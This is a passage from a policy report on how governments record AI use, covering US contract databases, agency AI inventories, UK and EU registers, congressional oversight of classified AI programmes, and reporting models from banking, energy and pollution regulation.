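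Automated agents are missing for a different reason. The DSA counts people and organisations, so an agent that runs 10,000 searches overnight adds at most one user to the total. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* (2026) reported that, according to Microsoft, Bing's worldwide figure of 1 billion excludes agents. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring an audience, but if people hand more of their searches to agents, the work passing through a few companies' systems could grow several times over while their user counts stay the same.

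## Government AI contracts and inventories of agency use

The DSA's user counts do not show how many of a service's users work for governments. In the United States, contract records show what agencies buy, and yearly inventories describe what they use AI for. The two are hard to combine because an inventory entry doesn't have to identify the contract that paid for the AI.

### How a contract becomes public

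When a US agency signs a contract, its contracting officer normally has three business days to report it to the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS). The report usually reaches the public website USAspending about two days later, according to *About the Data* (2025), the website's guide. Each report includes the supplier's name and identifier, the amount committed, a short description, and codes for the industry and the product or service. It also lists the supplier's parent company, so a searcher can group subsidiaries under one owner.

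In July 2025, the Defense Department announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as MeriTalk reported. OpenAI had signed its agreement in June. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page on a commercial site that republishes contract data, shows what a searcher can find about it:

| Field | Entry for OpenAI's award |
|---|---|
| Supplier | OpenAI Public Sector |
| Maximum value | $1,999,999 |
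| Description | Prototype frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains" |
| Product or service code | DA10, for business software supplied as a service |
| Industry code | Not reported |
| Place of work | Las Vegas |
| End date | June 2027 |
| Subcontracts | 0 |

The recorded maximum is 1% of the announced $200 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department committed just under $2 million at signing, and the record seems to list that initial amount as the value of the whole award. An amendment later extended the agreement by a year and raised its value by one dollar. If the other three records followed the same pattern, a search would show about $8 million of awards instead of $800 million.

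The entries also give conflicting locations. The listed place of work is Las Vegas, but the full description puts most of the work in the Washington area. A searcher can learn which office bought the AI and roughly why, but not which model it bought, how many people use it or what the agreement allows them to do with it.

### Why searches miss AI contracts

OpenAI's award might not appear on USAspending because it is an "other transaction agreement", which lets officials negotiate terms instead of using the standard federal ones. Anthropic also describes its award as an other transaction agreement. Poulson (2025), in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars*, reported that USAspending left out these agreements, although FPDS included them. Public searches of FPDS records moved to SAM.gov in February 2026, and full records there require a free account,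 according to Subramanian, who runs a contract-search company.

This omission matters more for frontier AI than for ordinary software. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that agencies sometimes used agreements outside the normal purchasing rules to develop more advanced AI. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) also found that the Defense Department does not track critical information about these agreements, so the department itself may struggle to tell whether they are working.

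The defence department also withholds its contract records for 90 days to reduce risks to military operations, so the public record of an award signed on 14 July would not appear until about 12 October. The delay matters little for awards above $9 million, which the department announces on the day, according to Subramanian. Smaller awards can go unnoticed for months. In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training", which HigherGov also lists. Because the agreement was below the announcement threshold, outsiders relying on official data would have had to wait until January to learn of it.

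The Cyber Command agreement has the code U012, for information technology training. Neither that code nor DA10 is specific to AI, so someone searching by code would have to go through many unrelated software and training contracts to find both.

Researchers therefore usually search the descriptions. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government* searched for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 663 contracts over five years, only 504 of which had a dollar value. This method finds OpenAI's award but would miss a contract described as "Claude licences" or "software renewal". According to the USAspending guide, some descriptions consist of administrative codes or contain no meaningful information.

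Even a good description of a contract may not separate AI from the other services it covers. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) describes an award that includes both AI and cloud services. If the department spent $50 million under it, the total would not show how much went to running Gemini and how much to storing files.

Purchases through resellers and cloud marketplaces hide the developer's name, as with the military's use of Claude through Palantir and Amazon. The parent-company field does not identify the developer either, because it lists the reseller's parent.

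Subcontract reports could fill this gap, since a main contractor must report subcontracts worth at least $30,000. But this requirement does not cover standing supply agreements that serve many customers, and many resellers may have such agreements with developers. Contractors file the reports themselves, and agencies vary widely in how closely they check them. Contractors often reported the same subcontracts again every month, so the reported total sometimes exceeded the value of the main contract. Controls introduced in March 2025 should prevent this in future. The zero in OpenAI's record could mean that it has no subcontractors or that nobody reported any.

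### What a one-dollar deal hides

Spending is a poor measure of use when a supplier charges almost nothing. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). The deal was one of several in the OneGov programme. By September 2026, its AI agreements had expanded access to AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, according to GSA.

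OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) states that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements. It gives the normal licence fee as $15 a month. At that price, a million licences would cost:

1,000,000 × $15 × 12 = $180 million a year

If the 24 largest federal agencies had all taken the $1 offer, they would have paid $24 in total. Some of those purchases may not appear in the contract data, because agencies only have to report contracts above a "micro-purchase" threshold, which was $10,000 in 2022.

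GSA puts the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion. For comparison, Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* found $5.6 billion of federal AI contracts over three years, or just under $1.9 billion a year. The two figures use different methods, and GSA does not explain how it calculated the savings. Even so, the discounts appear large enough to distort any estimate of government AI use based on spending.

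Under the next OpenAI deal, spending should better reflect how much agencies use the company's models. From October 2026 to the end of 2028, agencies will pay no licence fee and half the usual price for what they use. An agency that doubles its use of the same models will roughly double its bill. But comparisons with earlier years will be misleading, because an agency that used ChatGPT heavily for $1 in 2025 could appear to have started using it only when usage charges began.

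### What agencies must report about their use

Since December 2020, federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI, first under an executive order and later also under the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, decides what they report. In April 2025, its memorandum M-25-21 kept the yearly inventory and required agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses by April 2026. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, but it deals mainly with contract terms rather than public records.

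Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies describe most AI uses individually, including planned, active and recently retired ones. They report 20 common uses of commercial products, such as drafting documents and writing code, on a shorter list, but high-impact uses always need an individual entry.

An individual entry can include the supplier's name, the problem the AI is meant to solve and whether it involves personal data, but not the model or the number of users. The shorter list names the commercial product and estimates the number of licences or users. The US International Trade Commission (USITC), a small agency, lists Microsoft's Copilot for nine tasks in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), with 1 to 100 users for each. Adding the nine user counts together could count the same employees nine times.

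OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) asked for the contract number of any system developed under contract. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* noted that the 2025 form replaced this question with one asking for the supplier's name. The change made the inventory easier to read but harder to connect with spending. A reader can use a contract number to look up the supplier, the amount and every later amendment, but a name such as "Microsoft" could refer to any of the hundreds of contracts a large department may have.

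### The 2025 count

OMB published the combined 2025 inventory in April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 individual uses and gave these figures for the five agencies with the most:

| Agency | Uses reported for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 |
| NASA | 425 |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 |
| Energy | 340 |
| Justice | 314 |

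These five account for just over half of the total. About half of the listed uses were in operation or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact, and Veterans Affairs reported 215 of those.

News reports put the growth in listed uses since 2024 at either 105% or almost 70%. The higher figure starts from the 1,757 uses in an early version of the 2024 list, and the lower from about 2,130 in a later version. Much of the growth may not reflect greater use of AI. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, accounting for more than a quarter of the increase since the later version. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had started including research it previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

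The inventory gives some idea of which suppliers agencies use. Government Executive found 102 uses of Copilot and 25 of Anthropic's Claude, most of the latter at the State Department and Health and Human Services. But a single Copilot entry might cover 50 people or 50,000. A product's name also may not identify the model's developer, since Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. Anyone measuring the government's dependence on OpenAI would have to guess how many of the 102 Copilot entries to include.

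A yearly inventory is also slow to show changes. The administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms, but the 2025 inventory cannot show how quickly they did so.

### Exemptions and errors

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file inventories, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. Most basic and applied research is also exempt. Agencies can withhold a use from the public list if freedom-of-information law would protect it, but not merely to avoid embarrassment.

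These exceptions can cover much of an agency's AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Internal Revenue Service had 126 active uses in June 2025. It counted 65 of them, or 52%, as either too sensitive to publish or exempt research. OMB does require agencies to publish how many of their withheld uses have a waiver from the minimum safeguards, which shows that an agency can count such uses publicly without describing them.

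Auditors have found errors in agencies' inventories since the early ones. GAO found incomplete and inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for fiscal year 2022. The Small Business Administration published no inventories for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. It released its first in March 2026, and six months later its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

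The information that agencies leave out of their inventories is often the most useful. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that most of the 2025 entries gave no details about how the agency had obtained the system. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some agencies also do not give each use a permanent identifier, so a researcher cannot tell whether a renamed system is new.

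Agencies have some freedom to decide that a use is not high-impact, because the definition covers only AI that forms the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but not as high-impact in 2025. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including systems that help FBI offices decide which threats to look at first. An agency can reasonably say that an employee makes the final decision, but employees may not look at a threat in time if the AI ranks it last.

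### How the UK and EU records compare

The UK government requires its central departments to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Each record can include the supplier's company number, how the department bought the tool, and the model's name and version. Researchers can use the company number to match a record with company accounts and contract notices.

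The UK standard is government policy, not a law, and departments were slow to follow it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records online in January 2025. The standard's scope is also narrower than in the US. For example, a chatbot that civil servants use to draft internal memos would usually not need a record.

The EU's AI Act sets up a database for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare payment. Developers must register the systems they sell, and public authorities must register the ones they use. Private companies that buy a system do not have to register their use. Since the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until at least December 2027, the database may have few entries before then.

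Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a part of the EU database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read, and their entries require less information. Police have good reason to keep some methods secret, but the EU applies the restriction to the whole category. The US inventory is much more open about law enforcement. Brookings counted 170 law enforcement uses in the Justice Department's public list and 86 in the Department of Homeland Security's.

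| | US inventory | UK records | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Yes, if the agency answers | Yes | Yes |
| Underlying model | Not asked | Yes | Not asked |
| Contract number | Dropped in 2025 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Number of users | Only for common commercial uses | Not asked | Not asked |
| Policing and migration | Public unless the agency withholds a use | Central departments only | Non-public |

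### Joining contracts to inventories

Restoring the contract number to the US form would let researchers trace an inventory entry to its purchase. Four more facts would make this link useful for tracking, and other forms already collect most of them.

| Added field | What it would reveal | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who built the model behind a reseller's product | UK supplier field |
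| Model | Whether an agency uses a frontier model or an old one | UK records |
| Number of users, in bands | The scale of use, even when the price is $1 | US list of common commercial uses |
| Permitted uses | What the agency has agreed not to do with the model | "Intended purpose" in the EU database |

Suppose an agency has a $1 contract and lists the use as "document analysis" and the supplier as a reseller. With the extra fields, a reader could see that 30,000 employees use a model from Birch, a fictional developer, and that Birch's terms forbid surveillance. If the agency switched to a developer whose terms don't forbid surveillance, the description might stay the same, but the permitted-uses field would change.

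The paperwork would be modest. If reporting each of the roughly 1,800 uses in operation or in a pilot took half an hour, agencies would spend about 900 hours a year in total, less than half of one employee's working year. BIS expected its compute reports, since abandoned, to take 5,000 hours. Agencies could reduce the work further by using the contract number to fill in the supplier and price automatically.

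Getting accurate answers would be harder. Agencies already leave many questions blank, and adding five more could lead to more blanks unless OMB rejected incomplete entries. Models also change quickly, and some products let employees choose among several, so the model field could be out of date within months. The developer's name would stay accurate longer, so OMB should choose it if it adds only one of the four.

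Publishing the details could help an attacker find out which agencies use a vulnerable model. Developers might also object that permitted uses are confidential contract terms. Agencies could reduce both problems by naming the model's family instead of its exact version and describing permitted uses with categories from a standard list. They could still withhold sensitive entries, as they do now.

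These fields would not link the four defence awards to specific AI uses, because the Defense Department files no inventory. In 2024, OMB asked the department for aggregate figures on its AI uses, but the 2025 instructions do not include that requirement. If OMB restored it and asked for the number of uses by developer, outsiders could at least see whether the department relied on one company much more than the other three.

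## Classified AI programmes and reports to legislators

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies file no public AI inventory, so members of Congress are the main people outside the executive branch who see their classified information. Most of the rules for informing Congress long predate frontier AI. Legislators usually hear about a secret AI programme because it is also an intelligence activity, a restricted military project or an item in a classified budget.

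### What Congress receives

The President has the broadest reporting duty. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The President must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly. The committees don't have to approve an activity before it starts.

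Agency heads have a matching duty under the U.S. Code, which also covers significant intelligence failures. They can take into account the need to protect sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters", which gives them some room to delay or limit a briefing. The law doesn't define what makes an activity significant, so an agency might treat a new AI model as an ordinary software purchase and never report it.

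Covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad without revealing its role, has stricter rules. The President must sign a written "finding" that the action is necessary, and the intelligence committees normally receive it before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may limit notice to eight members of Congress: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee and the four party leaders. A finding must identify the agencies taking part but need not name their contractors, so it could omit the supplier of an AI model.

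The military's most closely held projects are special access programmes, which limit access more tightly than ordinary classification does. The Defense Department can't start one until 30 days after it notifies the defence committees, according to the U.S. Code. The same law required yearly reports on each programme's purpose, milestones and costs, including estimates for the next four years. That requirement ended on 31 December 2021, according to a note to the law, but the department must still notify the committees of new programmes.

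Some programmes avoid this system by using different access restrictions, called alternative compensatory control measures, which have their own yearly report. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises US law, neither the Defense Secretary nor the Director of National Intelligence may end the defence committees' access to classified programmes that the committees could see when the defence act for 2022 became law.

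| Channel | When | Which legislators | Staff support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activities | Continuously | The two intelligence committees | Cleared committee staff |
| Covert-action findings | Normally before the action starts | The same committees, or eight leaders | Cleared committee staff, but often none for the eight |
| Special access programmes | 30 days before a programme starts | Armed services and appropriations committees | A few specially cleared committee staff |
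| Sensitive details left out of special access reports | When the Secretary waives the normal report | The chairs and senior minority members of those committees and their defence subcommittees, at most 12 people | Very few, if any |
| Classified budget annexes | Yearly | The committees, and other members under each chamber's rules | Cleared committee staff |
| Reports ordered by defence and intelligence acts | As each act specifies | The committees named in the act | Cleared committee staff |

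Most legislators' office staff can't see the most restricted material. A member might read a short description of an AI programme in a secure room but be unable to ask an outside engineer whether it makes sense.

The budget annexes describe programmes and their funding, so they could reveal growth in AI spending, but they don't have to record whose model a programme uses, how many people use it or how much compute it takes. The public sees only totals. For 2024, Congress gave $76.5 billion to the national intelligence programme and $29.8 billion to the military intelligence programme, with no separate figure for AI.

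### The AI memorandum and its replacement

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, came with a governance framework that required national security agencies to inventory their high-impact AI uses every year. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to follow minimum safeguards unless a senior official granted a waiver.

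The inventories would have been the closest classified equivalent to the lists that civilian agencies publish, but they went to executive branch officials, so legislators would have had to ask for them.

President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the framework and its inventories. A White House fact sheet described NSM-25 as outdated and burdened by "ideological mandates".

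The new memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements". That policy is supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, so it could bring back a form of inventory. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex and an update to the directive on autonomous weapons by the same date, but it does not require a report to Congress.

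Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, such as the policy that no company should be able to disable or change an AI system the military relies on. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it within 30 days to two White House advisers. A list of these exceptions would show which suppliers the government cannot easily do without, but legislators do not receive it automatically.

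Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum loosens control. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and the June executive order on frontier models as signs of a more cautious approach. The memorandum's order for common methods of testing AI systems supports Klare's view. But EPIC's concern is more persuasive on reporting, because the memorandum ended a known list of duties and left officials to write new ones, partly in secret.

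### Notices about autonomous weapons

The AI reporting duties that survived 2026 are in the yearly defence authorisation acts, which, unlike a presidential memorandum, can be repealed only by Congress. The clearest of these duties concern autonomous weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three reporting duties connected to the directive.

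| Duty | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report changes to the directive within 30 days, with reasons | Act for 2024, section 251 | In force |
| Report each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Act for 2025, section 1066 | In force until the end of 2029 |
| Notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive | Act for 2026, section 1061 | In force |
| Test AI weapons and ensure human oversight before use | Senate bill for 2027 | Not law |

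The yearly report is the most useful for tracking. AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems* lists its required contents: weapons approved, waived from review, under review and rejected, with dates. Comparing two reports could show whether approvals were speeding up. The report can be unclassified with a secret annex, but the law doesn't require the department to publish the unclassified part. Waiver notices are more detailed and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

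Frontier models could still fall outside all three duties. The directive defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. If a model proposed 200 targets a day and an officer approved each one after looking at it for 20 seconds, the weapon would not belong on the yearly list, because a human would have selected every target. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed systems, and a chatbot that helps analysts write intelligence reports is not a weapon.

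*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. If the department changed its definition, the number of weapons on the list could fall without any change to the weapons themselves. However, the 2024 act would require the department to explain the new definition to Congress.

The 2027 bill could add more duties. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Legislators were still fighting over an unrelated measure in November. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate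 bill also mentions a ban on using AI to decide a nuclear launch.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate bill contains many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress seems to expect officials to respond slowly. The travel restriction is a small penalty, but it takes effect without a court case.

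### Where other AI laws stop

The EU's AI Act does not provide an alternative source of data, because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, including those of private contractors as well as governments. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU would have had difficulty including these systems.

A military system loses the exclusion if a government later uses it for ordinary policing. The exclusion also applies to systems and not to general-purpose models, so a developer that sells such a model in the EU must still document it even if an army also uses it. But that documentation wouldn't describe a version that the developer had adapted for an intelligence agency, with different restrictions and access to secret data.

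The three state laws have a similar limit because they exclude lawful federal activity, and states have little power to regulate federal operations anyway. Government lawyers generally decide whether a secret activity is lawful, and their opinions may also be secret. A developer could therefore omit a risk from its summary to California because of a legal judgment that California's officials can't read.

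### What the Anthropic dispute made public

In 2026 the public learned an unusual amount about Anthropic's military work because the company and the government went to court. The Defense Department had begun using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its normal terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

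Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this timeline from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Defense Department to put "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March he formally found that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk. The department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

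President Trump had also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth had banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI.

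The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Department of War "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national security work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

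Whoever was right, the dispute confirmed facts that belong in any basic register of government AI: when the department started using the model, which uses the contract prohibited, and what terms the government wanted instead. The 180-day limit also suggests that Claude was hard to remove. Outsiders had not learned any of this through mandatory reporting. The terms on permitted uses are especially important because they show where a private company's rules limited the state's power and how the state responded.

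Disputes are an unreliable source of information, though, because a company that accepts the government's terms has no reason to sue. The public is therefore least likely to see the contracts that give officials the most freedom. The courts also revealed little about which operations used Claude, how many people had access or what the model contributed. Outsiders can't tell whether the intelligence and defence committees already knew the contract's terms or learned them from the news.

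### The case for secrecy and the record of misleading Congress

The strongest reason to keep military AI secret is that enemies can often buy the same model. If a foreign army knew which commercial model identified vehicles in satellite images, it could test thousands of disguises on its own copy until one worked. Foreign spies who knew the supplier would also know which company's engineers to recruit. And a sudden rise in spending on one kind of system might reveal a planned operation.

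These are good reasons for withholding details from the public, but weaker ones for withholding them from cleared legislators, who need accurate information to do their jobs. Officials have misled those legislators, or kept them uninformed, several times.

President Reagan signed a finding in January 1986 that authorised arms sales to Iran and instructed the CIA not to tell Congress. Legislators learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. The scandal led to a 1991 law that tightened the rules on findings.

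In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, in public whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Three months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Clapper later apologised for the answer. Wyden had known that it was wrong but could not correct the public record without revealing classified information.

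The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2014 that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information about its detention and interrogation programme. The CIA disputed parts of the report. The agency's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed a computer network set up for the committee's investigation.

In all three cases, Congress already had a legal right to information but no way to notice that something was missing. Requiring officials to report the same measure every year would help, because they would have to either reveal any change in it or state something false in writing.

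### The British committee

The UK gives this work to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The committee oversees MI5, MI6, the signals agency GCHQ and some other intelligence work, but it can generally examine operations only after they have ended. It has no control over the agencies' budgets, whereas Congress can refuse to fund a programme.

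The British committee must report to Parliament every year, and its published reports mark each removed passage with asterisks. Outsiders who see asterisks in place of a figure therefore know that the figure exists and can check whether it is still missing the following year.

However, reports go to the Prime Minister first. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. An AI count would be much less useful before a vote if an elected leader could hold it back for nine months. A publication date fixed in law would be safer.

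### Surveillance counts as a model

American surveillance law shows how a government can publish figures about secret work without describing operations. Since 2015, the USA FREEDOM Act has required the Director of National Intelligence to publish yearly statistics on foreign-intelligence surveillance. They include the number of court orders and the estimated number of people targeted, but they don't identify those people. Under section 702, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, the agencies had about 268,600 targets in 2023 and 291,800 in 2024, a rise of 9%.

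These statistics have helped to expose how often the FBI searched section 702 data for information about Americans. It reported up to 3.4 million such searches in the year to November 2021. Officials said about 1.9 million concerned possible victims of foreign hacking, but the total alarmed legislators. The FBI changed its search tools and approval rules, and the number of searches fell by more than 90% in a year.

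In 2012, the government reported 212 applications to the surveillance court for business records, but the count did not show that some of them covered the phone records of millions of people. A count of secret AI programmes would be misleading in the same way unless it grouped them by number of users.

Three yearly counts would address the main questions about power. The figures below are invented.

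| Count | What it includes | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes using frontier models | Every classified programme that uses one, grouped by number of users | 40 | 60 |
| Waivers in force | Exceptions to AI safeguards and to the autonomous-weapons directive | 2 | 9 |
| Largest supplier's share | Programmes whose main model comes from the most-used developer | 45% | 80% |

Multiplying the first count by the third shows how dependence has changed:

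First year: 40 × 0.45 = 18 programmes with the largest supplier, 22 with others

Second year: 60 × 0.80 = 48 programmes with the largest supplier, 12 with others

The government has added programmes, come to rely more on one company, and exempted more systems from its own rules. Readers wouldn't know what any programme does or which company it is. Legislators would know which questions to ask, especially if the committees also received the list of programmes behind the totals.

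Security agencies could fairly object to copying the surveillance model exactly, because five new programmes would be much more noticeable in a total of 40 than one new target is in a total of 291,800. Publishing ranges instead of exact numbers, after a year's delay, would reduce the risk of revealing new activity. The waiver count should be the easiest to start with, because the department already has to notify Congress of each waiver under the weapons directive and the White House already receives the exceptions for suppliers.

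## Reporting systems in banking, energy, pollution and derivatives

Banks, investment funds, power plants, factories and derivatives traders already send governments regular reports on their own activities, including figures. Regulators made mistakes in designing some of these reporting systems. They could easily repeat those mistakes in a reporting duty for AI, but they have since learned how to fix several of them.

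| System | Who files | What they report | When | Scale | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call Reports (US) | Insured banks and savings associations of any size | Dollars | Every quarter | About 4,500 banks at the end of 2024 | Regulators and, for most items, the public |
| Form PF (US) | Advisers with at least $150 million in private funds | Dollars | Every year, or every quarter for large hedge fund advisers | 3,999 advisers | Financial regulators, while the public sees totals |
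| Form EIA-860 (US) | Operators of power plants of at least 1 megawatt | Megawatts, for each generator | Every year, by the end of February | Over 6,700 operators | The public, apart from a few items |
| Toxics Release Inventory (US) | Plants in listed industries that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical | Pounds, for each chemical | Every year, by 1 July | Almost 21,000 plants for 2010 | The public |
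| Derivatives reports (EU) | Both parties to a contract | The contract's terms and value | By the next business day | 35 million records of open contracts | Regulators, each within its own field |

### Banks, funds and power plants

A Call Report is a bank's balance sheet and income statement in a standard form. The *General Instructions* (2017) of the FFIEC, the council of US bank regulators, require one from every national bank, savings association and insured state bank. All the banks report their position as of the same date. Reports for 31 March 2026 were due by 30 April, and banks with several foreign offices had five more days, according to RegAlert's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income for First Quarter 2026* (2026). The FFIEC lets most purely domestic banks with less than $5 billion in assets use a shorter form.

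Software checks each report on arrival. According to FFIEC's *Managing Call Reports*, if a report fails, the bank gets a notice that lists every failed check in plain English, with the figures involved. The bank can then correct the report and resubmit it. The notice also gives the bank's number in three regulators' records, so nobody has to match banks by name.

Form PF covers advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds. The SEC adds up the assets of an adviser and its related persons before applying the $150 million threshold, so a firm can't avoid filing by splitting itself up. Many advisers file yearly and large hedge fund advisers file quarterly, according to Mondaq's *SEC Again Extends Compliance Deadline for Form PF Amendments*. Individual filings are confidential, and the public sees only the totals in the SEC's *Private Fund Statistics*, so outsiders can't spot an error in one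 adviser's figures.

In April 2026 the SEC and CFTC proposed raising the filing threshold for Form PF to $1 billion. That would cut the number of filers from 3,999 to about 2,280, according to Finance Magnates' *SEC, CFTC Delay Private Fund Reporting as Filing Pool May Shrink 43%*. The form would still cover more than 90% of private funds' gross assets, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026). A high threshold therefore loses little useful data if the aim is to track the largest owners.

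Adding questions to Form PF has been much harder. Regulators adopted a more detailed version in February 2024 and have postponed it four times. Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date* gives the current start date as 1 July 2027.

Form EIA-860 is the closest model for AI compute because it records machines at particular places. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) asks for each plant's address and coordinates and each generator's capacity. Filers state whether they own the plant, operate it or manage it for someone else, and a separate schedule covers generators that have several owners or are owned by someone other than the operator. Only the operator files for a jointly owned plant, which prevents double counting. The EIA gives every plant a code, and an operator can't reuse an old generator's identifier for its replacement. The agency estimates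 the form takes 16 hours to complete.

EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026) records 6,118 responses from 6,200 operators for 2023, or 98.7%. Staff follow up with the others by email, phone and letter, and then contact the operators' managers. Some responses were missing because plants had changed owners, so the agency built a central list of plant owners for all its survey staff. The EIA withholds only contact details, construction costs and one measure of fuel efficiency.

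Even so, the survey misses several hundred to more than a thousand backup generators, according to EIA's *Supporting Statement* for a new survey. To find them, the agency is collecting records from the 56 offices that issue air-pollution permits in the states, territories and Washington, D.C. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2026) estimates that this will take those offices 280 hours a year in total. Large data centres usually have backup generators too, so the same permits could help officials find AI sites whose owners had not filed.

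### Toxic releases and monitor readings

Reported toxic releases fell by 30% between 2001 and 2010, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*. Supporters of disclosure could see this as evidence that publishing the data makes companies pollute less.

Research on share prices gives that view some support. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in 1989 when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published the figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. But both the 30% fall and the cuts that Konar and Cohen measured are based on the companies' own figures.

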